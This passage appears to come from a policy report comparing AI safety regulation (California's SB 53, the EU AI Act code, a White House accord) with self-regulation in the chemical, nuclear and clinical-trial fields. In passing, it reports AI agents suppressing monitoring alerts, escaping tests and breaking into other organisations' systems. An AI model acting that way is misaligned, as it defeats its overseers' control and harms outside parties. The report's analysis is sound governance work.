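The definition of a critical safety incident helps to explain this. Three of its four categories require death, bodily injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injures nobody and does far less than $1 billion of damage can easily fall outside all four. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that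 Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. Neither the caption nor the introduction cites SB 53, and press accounts of the claims don't mention it.

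SB 53 could still matter in the case. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and the word "unlawful" lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other statutes. In his introduction, Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing "to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a framework. But the state can make that accusation as part of a deception claim without proving that OpenAI violated SB 53.

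The older laws also offer stronger remedies. SB 53's penalty clause allows only fines. In the lawsuit, California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). At that rate, 400 violations would bring one defendant's penalties to $1 million, and the total has no fixed ceiling. If a court counted each customer OpenAI had misled as a separate violation, a million customers would mean penalties of up to $2.5 billion per defendant.

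### How safety statements become evidence

California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by repeatedly saying that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. According to the state, OpenAI knew its safeguards were inadequate, missed or ignored warning signs for weeks, and learned of the July incident only when Hugging Face told it. If a court agrees, OpenAI's assurances would be deceptive business practices. The state generally doesn't have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone, only that its statements were likely to mislead the public.

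The state also uses OpenAI's more candid publications to show what the company knew. Bonta cites an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also cites a paper, published a month later, in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

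A company's lawyers could conclude from this that it should publish less of both. But the case against OpenAI also covers what it withheld. According to Xinhua, the company told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state also accuses it of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If these claims succeed, it will be risky for a company that has made reassuring statements to leave out the bad news.

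OpenAI denies that it has been secretive. A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the incident, including publishing technical and independent reports. He said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Private groups are trying a similar approach against more companies. Only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, but private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law if they have lost money or property. Four non-profits prepared such a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX that same month. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' leaders at length on the dangers of AI, including Anthropic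 chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to prospective investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The non-profits' use of safety statements is more troubling than the state's deception claim. Bonta is trying to penalize OpenAI for reassurances he says were false, while the non-profits accept the companies' warnings as true and cite them as evidence that the companies should be stopped. A court may well reject the non-profits' claim, but while it is pending, executives have a reason to be less frank about risk.

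### Whether the law rewards vague promises

If a company can be fined for breaking its own rules, it has an incentive to write vague ones, because breaches are harder to prove. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has a 10% chance of failing to apply a safeguard it promised, and that a proven breach would cost it $20 million in fines, legal fees and lost business. If it promised a specific measure before a specific date, outsiders might be able to prove the breach 80% of the time, for an expected cost of $1.6 million. If it promised only "appropriate safeguards", they might succeed 10% of the time, for an expected cost of $200,000. The vague wording would save the developer $1.4 million without making anyone safer.

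Supporters of the law can reply that outsiders can see when a framework is vague, because companies have to publish their frameworks and explain any material change. Watchdogs can compare versions and companies, and would see if a company replaced a numerical limit with "appropriate safeguards". The attorney general could also argue that a sufficiently empty framework fails to describe the ten subjects that the law lists, although nobody has tested this argument in court.

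The reply works better for some kinds of vagueness than for others. Readers could see at once that xAI had written only that it "may publish" its test results. But the Preparedness Framework had been public for about ten months before the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, and the disputed condition became important only when a model reached High in cybersecurity. A contract clause can likewise look clear until an unexpected case arises. Even when people notice vague wording, somebody has to penalize it. Customers have rarely penalized companies that published no report at all, so they seem unlikely to object to a loosely worded framework.

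Companies have made some specific commitments since the law took effect and loosened others. OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework three months after the first complaint, and its numbered tiers are specific enough for an outsider to check. Anthropic loosened its promise to pause in February 2026, but it blamed competition, not the law. OpenAI's handling of the tiers will be a better test of whether the law makes companies vaguer. It could start publishing them, or it could quietly remove the promise to do so in the next annual review. If it removed the promise, the Midas Project's complaint would have made the framework less useful.

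The objection is much weaker against the parts of SB 53 that lawmakers wrote themselves. Companies cannot weaken the requirement to publish a report by the day of release, or the list of what the report must contain. Legislators could extend this approach by requiring every report to state each danger threshold, the model's result and the safeguard that follows. However, a fixed list can go out of date as models change, which is a large part of the argument for letting companies write their own frameworks.

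In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI itself called on California to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that this was a change of position, because the company had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) had asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lawmakers accepted only a small part of this, allowing the state to recognise equivalent federal rules on incident reporting.

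Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new requirements could become a "moat" that protects established companies, because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for the staff and monitoring. OpenAI made much the same argument in 2025 when opposing stricter state rules. The concern is weaker if the requirements apply only to large frontier developers, since a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue would be exempt unless it had a large affiliate. Kimura accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they helped OpenAI.

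The proposal would have turned one of OpenAI's assurances into a rule worded by the state. Three months later, Bonta sued OpenAI for allegedly failing to do the kind of monitoring the company had asked California to require.

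## The European code of practice and the White House accord

The European Union and the White House have both asked AI companies to sign safety promises. In Europe, signing is one way to comply with a law that also applies to companies that don't sign. No law requires companies to follow the White House accord, so a company that breaks its promise faces no official penalty.

### What signing the European code gains a company

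The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

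These duties are broad, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in the details. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that refuse to sign have to prove compliance by other means. The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. It can still penalize a signatory that breaks the Act, but it can take the company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

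The code may have become the standard even for companies that refused to sign it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, expects providers to have signed or to be "complying with its three chapters another way", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. This is a reading of the Office's first formal letters by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU.

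### Reports to the AI Office and reports to the public

The safety chapter treats the regulator as the main reader of a safety report. Signatories owe the AI Office far more than they owe the public:

| Information | What the AI Office gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The full text, within five business days of its adoption | A summary, if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
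| Safety report on a new model | The full report by release, or up to 15 business days later if the company supplies an interim report and is acting in good faith | A summary on the same condition, without sensitive details |
| Serious incident | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing required |

The full report has to explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would change its mind. It also includes examples of what the model was asked in tests and how it answered. The company can black out commercial secrets in a public summary, but not in the full report. If a new model is about as safe as one the company has already assessed, the code doesn't require a public summary.

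A company could therefore keep every promise in the safety chapter without publishing anything that most people would recognise as a system card. If the code had been in force when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google would have had to give the AI Office a full or interim report by release day, but customers might have waited just as long for a public one.

There are good reasons to give a regulator more information than the public. An official can ask follow-up questions and can read exactly how testers got past a model's safeguards, details that would be dangerous to publish. Companies may also admit more when their rivals can't read what they submit.

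But private reports don't help the customers, researchers and watchdogs who have applied most of the pressure so far. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of leaving risk tiers out of its system cards only because the cards were public. The regulator also needs enough people to read what it receives. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and a single Anthropic system card can exceed 300 pages.

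Legally required public reports can also reveal little beyond who has filed them. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compares 11 of the training-data summaries that the Act requires. Providers report the amount of text by choosing one of three bands, the highest of which covers anything above 10 trillion tokens (the chunks of text a model processes). That band includes both GPT-5.5 and an open model with only three billion parameters. Google answered three of the six questions about where its data came from.

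### Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. Meta refused on 18 July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

xAI signed only the safety chapter, at the end of that month. It supported the Act's aims on safety but objected that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions were an overreach. It still had to comply with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

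Neither company seems to have suffered a public penalty for its choice. Both later published training-data summaries, because the Act requires them of non-signatories too. Maynard calls xAI the first provider in the dataset to file one without signing the code, although the same dataset includes Meta's Muse Spark. According to Maynard, xAI said in its summary that it had not signed the code and that it honours copyright opt-outs directly. xAI probably meant the copyright chapter, since it did sign the safety chapter.

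Meta refused to sign the code but later published about 160 pages on Muse Spark's safety. xAI signed the safety chapter and dated its first model card 20 days after signing, but it was late again with Grok 4.5 a year later. That delay may not have broken the code, because xAI could have given the AI Office a full report on time, which outsiders can't check. Publicly, Meta has reported more about its recent models than xAI has.

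### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could not fine anyone under these rules. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

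The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described them to Euractiv two days later. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety advice, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quotes her as saying some providers got no safety request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. She didn't name the providers that received safety requests or those that didn't.

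If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for not answering. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may help it find problems that companies leave out of their reports.

The Commission toughened its language after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems that summer. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could even recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic had both received requests. The AI Office had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

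Signing the code in full did not protect either company from scrutiny. The break-ins would have attracted attention anyway, so this doesn't make the signature worthless. The episode does show an advantage of a regulator over a scorecard. If a company's published evidence is inadequate, researchers can lower its grade, but the AI Office can demand the evidence it hasn't published.

Whether the Act covers these incidents is in dispute. It generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the OpenAI agent had escaped from a test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiries as a test of that exclusion. The Commission says its powers are sufficient, but legal experts have questioned how far they extend (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). By early December the Commission had not announced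 a fine or a recall of any general-purpose model.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

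The text takes up about a page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. It covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
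3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

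| What each company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

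Somewhat oddly, a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably check. There is also no deadline for finishing the audit, so a company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, even if the audit took two years. The commitment to a board review is even weaker, since the companies only "will aim" to hold it, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

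None of the four layers calls for a public report. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the December terms don't give the task force a copy. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a separate voluntary programme under which companies can submit models to the government for confidential testing up to 30 days before release. The government may learn more that way, but the public would not see those results either.

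### Who chooses the auditors

Each company hires its own auditor and presumably pays for the work. Public companies pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors have to meet professional standards and follow rules on independence. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then certify that they work, or agree to examine only the safest parts of the business.

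Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and stands to gain from stricter standards for auditors, but the point is still a good one. An auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to avoid reporting bad news, and if only the board sees the report, outsiders can't tell whether it was too lenient. Publishing even a short statement of who did the audit, what it covered and what it left out would make a weak audit easier to spot.

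*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a signatory that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It might have some indirect legal force, because a company that falsely announced hiring an independent auditor could face a deception claim like the one California has brought against OpenAI. A company that admitted it was late would avoid such a claim.

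In 2023 the companies promised to publish safety reports on significant new models, but nobody was responsible for checking that they did. The 2026 accord makes auditors and boards responsible for checking, and the task force has at least followed up with dates, but the companies have not promised to publish the auditors' findings. Reporters could see for themselves that Google had released a model without a report, but it would be much harder for them to learn that an auditor had found a company's controls inadequate.

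### Do pledges prevent laws or prepare for them?

Critics of voluntary pledges argue that the pledges let politicians say they have dealt with a problem, which takes the pressure to legislate off lawmakers. Defenders argue that pledges let governments and companies try out rules before the rules become compulsory.

The 2026 accord looks more like the critics' description. Five days earlier, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner had introduced a bill to create a permanent AI safety board, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). At the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump said that the companies should police themselves. His adviser David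 Sacks said that they were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

This shows that the administration preferred a pledge to a law, but not that the pledge prevented a law. The administration would probably have opposed the Schatz-Warner bill even without the accord. The accord also allows its measures to be made law later, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering this.

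The Biden administration intended its pledges to lead to something binding. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them "an important bridge to government action". An executive order built on the commitments within weeks, but Trump rescinded it, and Congress never passed a law to replace it. California went further with SB 53, which required the kind of safety framework that leading companies had already adopted voluntarily.

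Europe is weaker evidence for either side, because the Act came before the code and companies signed knowing they would have to comply anyway. Voluntary practice may still have shaped the details, since the code's safety chapter requires a framework much like the one companies had promised at Seoul. But the Commission's power to send OpenAI a formal demand comes from the Act, and it would have that power even if OpenAI had never signed the code.

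The two American cases suggest that a pledge matters less than what the government behind it wants to do next. The pledge's content also matters, because lawmakers need to know what companies can do and where they fall short. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 is itself partly meant to produce such evidence for later policy. Years of public system cards gave California practices to copy and obvious gaps to fill. The accord will give Congress much less evidence if only company boards see the audits. The companies have agreed to announce only one of the five items due by the end of January, the plan for technical controls.

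## Safety programmes in the chemical and nuclear industries

The American nuclear and chemical industries both began policing themselves after disasters, but they gave their programmes very different powers. The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant. INPO sends inspectors into every plant and shares their reports with an insurer, and a federal regulator can close a plant that doesn't improve. The chemical industry started Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. For more than a decade, Responsible Care didn't require outside checks on whether members were following it.

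### What Responsible Care asked of its members

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). Polls also showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so accidents at careless firms hurt careful firms too.

The chemical industry's trade association made Responsible Care a condition of membership for its roughly 180 firms. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as pollution, process safety and emergency planning. The codes specified practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. King and Lenox point out that a firm could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

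Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association's policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the codes, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never done so. This was partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other. The association relied instead on what one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", embarrassing slow firms in front of their peers and offering them help.

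### More pollution, fewer accidents

King and Lenox tested whether members cut their toxic emissions faster than other chemical firms. They used government data on 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. To allow for differences in toxicity, they divided the pounds of each chemical released by the smallest spill of that chemical that requires an emergency response. A pound of arsenic therefore counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

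Responsible Care members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and in the main analysis they also improved more slowly. When King and Lenox used a stricter method that looked only at changes within each firm, the difference was no longer statistically significant, largely because few firms joined or left during the period. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up members' progress, but weak evidence that it slowed it. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but only non-members improved faster after 1990 than before.

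A firm that struggles to cut pollution might join Responsible Care for advice, so its slow progress could be a reason for joining rather than a result. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the two using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. One of their methods relied on conditions at a firm's other plants. Their earlier working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, uses Dow Chemical as an example. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but the pressure doesn't directly change emissions at Dow's plant in Louisiana. Any difference in the Louisiana plant's emissions associated with membership is then more likely to be an effect of the programme.

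They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of typical reductions. The method assumes that cleaner technology doesn't spread between a company's plants, which is debatable. But neither study found evidence that members cut pollution faster because of the programme.

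The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 such accidents per 100 plants each year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. However, the researchers estimate that members would have had 4.31 without the programme, and that it prevented about 69% of their accidents.

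The true effect may be much smaller. The estimate implies that without Responsible Care, members' plants would have been nearly four times as dangerous as everyone else's, and it is significant only at the 10% level, the loosest that researchers normally use. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, less than a quarter as large. The study found no clear effect on fatal accidents.

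Finger and Gamper-Rabindran plausibly explain why the programme reduced accidents but not pollution. Preventing accidents depends heavily on managers' attention, which a programme can direct by making chief executives sign reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings. Preventing accidents also saves the company money on liability and insurance, and workers have an obvious reason to cooperate. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and the government did not regulate several of the chemicals, so a firm could spend a lot and gain little.

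### Why a bad firm might join

A programme that nobody checks can benefit a bad firm more than a good one. If outsiders can't tell members apart, they have to treat every member as average. Suppose they rate each one 50 out of 100 (the numbers here are invented). A firm whose record deserves a 20 gains 30 points by joining, while a firm that deserves an 80 loses 30. Economists call this adverse selection. King and Lenox add that membership works as a kind of insurance, because after an accident a firm can say it was following accepted practice. With that protection, it may put less effort into safety.

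King and Lenox found no sign that clean firms were leaving or that dirty ones were rushing to join after 1990, although in theory the good firms would eventually leave and membership would become worthless. Large, well-known companies had a separate reason to belong. A firm like DuPont had so much to lose from the industry's bad reputation that improving that reputation was worthwhile even if other firms contributed nothing.

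Outside checks are the obvious remedy, and the industry eventually adopted them. By October 2002, it was responding to the research by pointing to a new management system and a security programme with "third-party verification", according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Independent certification became compulsory for every participant in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report and says his research with Lenox had "a direct role" in helping the programme achieve its promise. But all the pollution and accident figures above end by 2001, so they can't show whether certification made plants cleaner or safer. A certifier could also confirm that a firm has a good management system without finding out whether its emissions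 have fallen.

### How INPO puts pressure on a nuclear plant

Every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which has 22 members. Its teams visit each plant about every two years and judge it against standards that often go beyond federal rules. Many of the inspectors work at other companies' plants, and INPO expected to borrow about 650 of them for short assignments in 2025. Each plant gets a written report and an overall grade. INPO describes the system in a chapter of *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator.

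INPO keeps the reports and grades confidential, but according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*, chief executives see a ranking of the industry from best to worst at a closed session of INPO's yearly conference. The utilities' collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also receives the reports, and INPO's evaluations affect members' premiums. Devanney, a commentator who much prefers INPO to the NRC, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

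If a company doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive can go to the company's chief executive, then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. INPO must also make sure the NRC learns of any violation of federal rules that the company has failed to report.

INPO does not lobby for nuclear power, which helps its credibility. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), from the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes the opposite arrangement in the oil industry. The American Petroleum Institute wrote the industry's safety standards and was also its main lobbyist. One industry representative told the commission that those standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could easily reach.

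Joseph Rees, who wrote the best-known history of INPO, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. According to King and Lenox, he partly credited the small number of companies, regulation that limited competition between them, and the NRC, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". His judgement is harder to test than the claims for Responsible Care because every nuclear operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare, and the NRC regulated the same plants throughout.

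### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how INPO's warnings escalated and how much they depended on the NRC. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a private letter to the board of the plant's operator, Philadelphia Electric. The company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC. The NRC gave its own account that October in its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988).

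| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds that performance is declining and warns the chief executive |
| June 1985 | An NRC inspector sees an operator apparently asleep on duty |
| December 1985 | INPO inspects again, earlier than normal, and gives the plant a 5, its lowest grade |
| June 1986 | The NRC proposes a fine, after three earlier ones that also involved staff errors |
| October 1986 | INPO finds some improvement and raises the grade to 4 |
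| 31 March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut down |
| August 1987 | Pate tells a committee of the board that the company's planned changes are unlikely to last |
| September 1987 | INPO gives the plant a 5 again |
| January 1988 | Pate writes to the committee and asks the company to send copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC |
| October 1988 | The NRC accepts a revised plan for restarting the plant |

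INPO's private warnings did not fix the plant's problems. In January 1986, Pate told Philadelphia Electric's chief executive, James Everett, that standards there were "unacceptably low", but found the company's managers defensive. INPO's three evaluations in less than two years failed to reveal how bad conditions were. The company had hired six engineers from General Electric to help make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to the company's managers and, when that changed nothing, told the NRC, which closed the plant within days.

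Witnesses later told the company's investigators that everyone in the control room had been asleep on one occasion, and that operators had played video games and fought with rubber bands there. INPO did not read these interviews until December 1987, after the company had refused one request and Pate had insisted.

INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. Philadelphia Electric had told the NRC that the problems lay mainly at the plant, not at headquarters. Pate rejected this in his letter. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", but blamed senior managers for tolerating low standards and making scapegoats of the operators. Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, about three weeks after the letter, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988) records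 the company's announcement on 7 March that Everett would retire the following month. In April the new chief executive agreed with the NRC that the shutdown order had been necessary, according to the NRC's *Meeting Summary* (1988).

The timing suggests that Pate's letter helped to force out the company's leaders, but by then the company's reactors had been idle for more than nine months and the NRC had already rejected its first recovery plan. Pate had been giving much the same warnings since 1985, when the plant was still running and Everett could ignore him.

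### What AI developers have in common with either industry

Nuclear operators had strong reasons to care about each other's failures, hence the title of Rees's history, *Hostages of Each Other*. The Oil Spill Commission says the reaction to Three Mile Island kept the American industry from expanding for more than three decades. Devanney writes that federal liability law in effect makes operators insure each other. Chemical companies mainly shared a reputation, and as King and Lenox point out, a trade association can protect a reputation through publicity without its members' plants polluting any less.

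AI developers seem closer to the chemical companies in this respect. Grok's scandals mostly hurt xAI, and its rivals could hope to win its customers, whereas a nuclear utility in the 1980s had little chance of taking customers from Philadelphia Electric. A serious AI accident could still lead governments to restrict every developer, which would give developers a reason to watch each other more closely.

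No one inspects all frontier developers as INPO inspects nuclear plants. xAI could sign the Seoul commitments and later release Grok 4 without a safety report because signing involved no inspection. The outside auditors promised in the White House accord may do some of this inspection, though each company will choose its own. Nuclear operators let rivals' engineers inspect their plants, but AI developers probably would not, because they have many more commercial secrets to protect from each other.

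Insurers have not publicly taken on the role in AI that Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited plays for nuclear plants. The closest parallel is Apple's threat to remove Grok from its app store over sexualised images. The nearest equivalent to the NRC's power to close a plant is the European Commission's unused power to restrict access to a model.

If AI developers set up a body with all of INPO's advantages, it might still tell the public little. INPO believes that plant staff speak frankly only when they trust that their words will stay private, so it bars members from sharing its reports with outsiders. People living near Peach Bottom had no right to know that INPO had given the plant its lowest grade in 1985. They learned more from the NRC, which held public meetings near the plant and published its reasons for accepting the restart plan. To keep the public informed, an AI inspectorate modelled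 on INPO would need a similarly open regulator alongside it, or developers would have to keep publishing system cards.

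## Clinical trials, liquor advertising and automated driving after firms did not comply

Nuclear inspectors could rely on a regulator with the power to close a plant. Medical journals, broadcasters and road safety officials had different powers over firms that didn't comply, and sometimes had none. Registering clinical trials became normal, though many results still go unreported. The American liquor industry's ban on broadcast advertising collapsed within months of the first breach. Voluntary safety reports on driverless cars never became general practice, and the US government made crash reports compulsory instead.

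| | Clinical trials | Liquor advertising | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the norm asked | Register trials and publish the results | Keep spirits advertisements off radio and television | Publish a safety self-assessment |
| Who defected | Companies and universities with unfavourable results | Seagram, then its trade association | More than half of developers |
| Who could punish them | Medical journals and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Broadcasters and, indirectly, Congress | States that issue permits |
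| What they did | Journals turned away unregistered trials; the FDA fined nobody for at least 12 years | National networks refused the advertisements | Some states read the reports before issuing permits |
| How long the norm lasted | Registration has been usual since 2005 | 60 years on radio, 48 on television | It never became general after 2017 |

### Why unpublished trials mislead doctors

Suppose 20 teams test a useless drug and one gets a good result by chance. If all 20 publish, doctors can see that the drug doesn't work, but if only the lucky team does, every paper they can find will favour the drug, even though nobody has written anything false.

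*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* measured publication bias in trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs. Before a 2007 law on reporting applied, 72 of the 101 trials supporting the approvals had positive results. All 72 were published, none with a misleading interpretation. Of the other 29, 10 were never published and 7 were published with a misleading interpretation. A doctor who read all 91 published trials and took the 7 misleading ones as positive would have counted 87% as positive, compared with 71% of all 101 trials.

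Such gaps have led to wrong conclusions about which treatments work and to clinical guidelines based on incomplete evidence, according to *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials*.

Under the theory of unravelling, doctors should have treated unpublished results as bad news, but they often couldn't because they didn't know that a trial had taken place. A missing system card is easier to notice because the public can see that the model has been released. But a dangerous-capability test that a developer ran and left out of the card is as hard to notice as an unpublished trial.

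### The journals' rule

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would stop publishing trials that researchers had not registered. Trials that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005 had to be in a public registry before the first patient enrolled. Older trials had until 13 September 2005 to register. A registry qualified only if a non-profit body ran it and anyone could read it free online. According to *The ICMJE and URM*, only the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov qualified in 2004.

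The threat worked because sponsors, the companies or institutions responsible for trials, had to register a trial before they knew how it would turn out. Almost any large trial might produce a result worth publishing in a leading journal, so registering all of them was safest. If a trial then failed, its entry stayed in the registry, and outsiders could ask what had happened to it.

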